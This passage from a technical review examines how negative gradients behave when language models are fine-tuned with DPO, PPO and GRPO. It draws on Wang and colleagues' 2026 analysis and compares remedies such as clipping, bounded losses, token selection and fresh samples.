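Whether a rare failure deserves a penalty also depends on how much harm it does. Osband argues that pushing down an already unlikely action has limited value. That is reasonable for a misread digit, but RePULSe addresses replies so harmful that even one in 10,000 attempts may be unacceptable. The gate would remove most of the penalty such a reply should get.

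### When in training the penalty helps

The effect of negative weights can also change during a run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the finished model's replies to held-out prompts to represent the endpoint of training. At earlier checkpoints, they compare gradients to estimate separately whether the positive and negative parts of the update make those replies more or less likely. The combined estimate closely matches the actual change after one update.

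In DPO, the effects of the positive and negative parts of the gradient depended on the prompts. On prompts like those in training, the positive part had most of the effect. On related but different prompts, the negative part at first moved the model away from its eventual replies. Later in training, the negative part moved the model towards those replies, while the positive part moved it away. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in a Pythia model and a similar one in a Qwen model. They interpret the negative part's early effect as regularisation that restrains the positive part, and suggest that its later effect may help DPO generalise.

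In PPO and GRPO, the negative part of the gradient mostly opposed the positive part and had no stable direction. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with keeping the model exploring. But with fresh samples and a group-mean baseline, both parts should point the same way on average for any single prompt. The opposition may therefore come from reused samples, clipping, or the two parts weighting easy and hard prompts differently.

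A model that moves towards its final replies isn't necessarily improving, since those replies may be bad. Methods that vary the strength of the negative gradient during training provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues report that these methods beat versions with a fixed strength in preference training, reasoning and tool use.

### Which remedy addresses which harm

| Remedy | Damage through shared text | Penalty that doesn't fade |
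|---|---|---|
| Smaller negative weights | Less damage, but less benefit too | Slower, still without limit |
| Clipping | No effect on the first update | Stops within a batch, can restart in the next |
| Bounded loss | Little effect on likely tokens | Fades as the output becomes unlikely |
| Token selection | Spares the shared tokens | No effect on the remaining tokens |
| Fresh samples | Damage can remain | Unlikely mistakes rarely return |

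With an unbounded penalty, reducing the negative weight from −1 to −0.2 means it takes about five times as many updates to push an unlikely output down equally far, but the loss still has no minimum. In RIFT, weights of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 gave average accuracies of 37.5, 36.8 and 37.2 percent, differences well within the variation between runs. But RIFT's penalty was already bounded, so these results are little evidence about unbounded penalties. A smaller negative weight isn't always better either, since Weighted-REINFORCE did well with negative weights ten times as large as its positive ones.

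Clipping can't explain or prevent the displacement that Deng and colleagues measured, because they made only one update and clipping has no effect until the policy has changed. Clipping also removes the penalty on a wrong token only once that token has become sufficiently less likely. If the token has instead become five times more likely since sampling, its penalty is five times as large, so a few such tokens can dominate an update.

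A bounded loss is poorly suited to protecting correct answers because it reduces the penalty most on improbable tokens, where the solution may have gone wrong. RIFT's linear penalty multiplies the push on each token by the token's probability, so a routine step with probability 0.95 keeps 95 percent of its penalty, while an unusual slip with probability 0.05 keeps 5 percent. The text that wrong answers share with correct ones usually consists of routine steps, so it is still penalised strongly, which can damage correct answers. NTHR instead selects tokens by their similarity to correct answers, which suits this problem better, although its accuracy gains are unproven.

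Fresh samples are the most effective protection against a penalty that never fades, because the model stops generating mistakes it has unlearned and so is no longer penalised for them. They don't protect correct answers that share text with mistakes. Larger groups might help protect those answers, since they give a better estimate of how often a shared opening leads to a correct answer, but Deng and colleagues measured displacement only with groups of eight.
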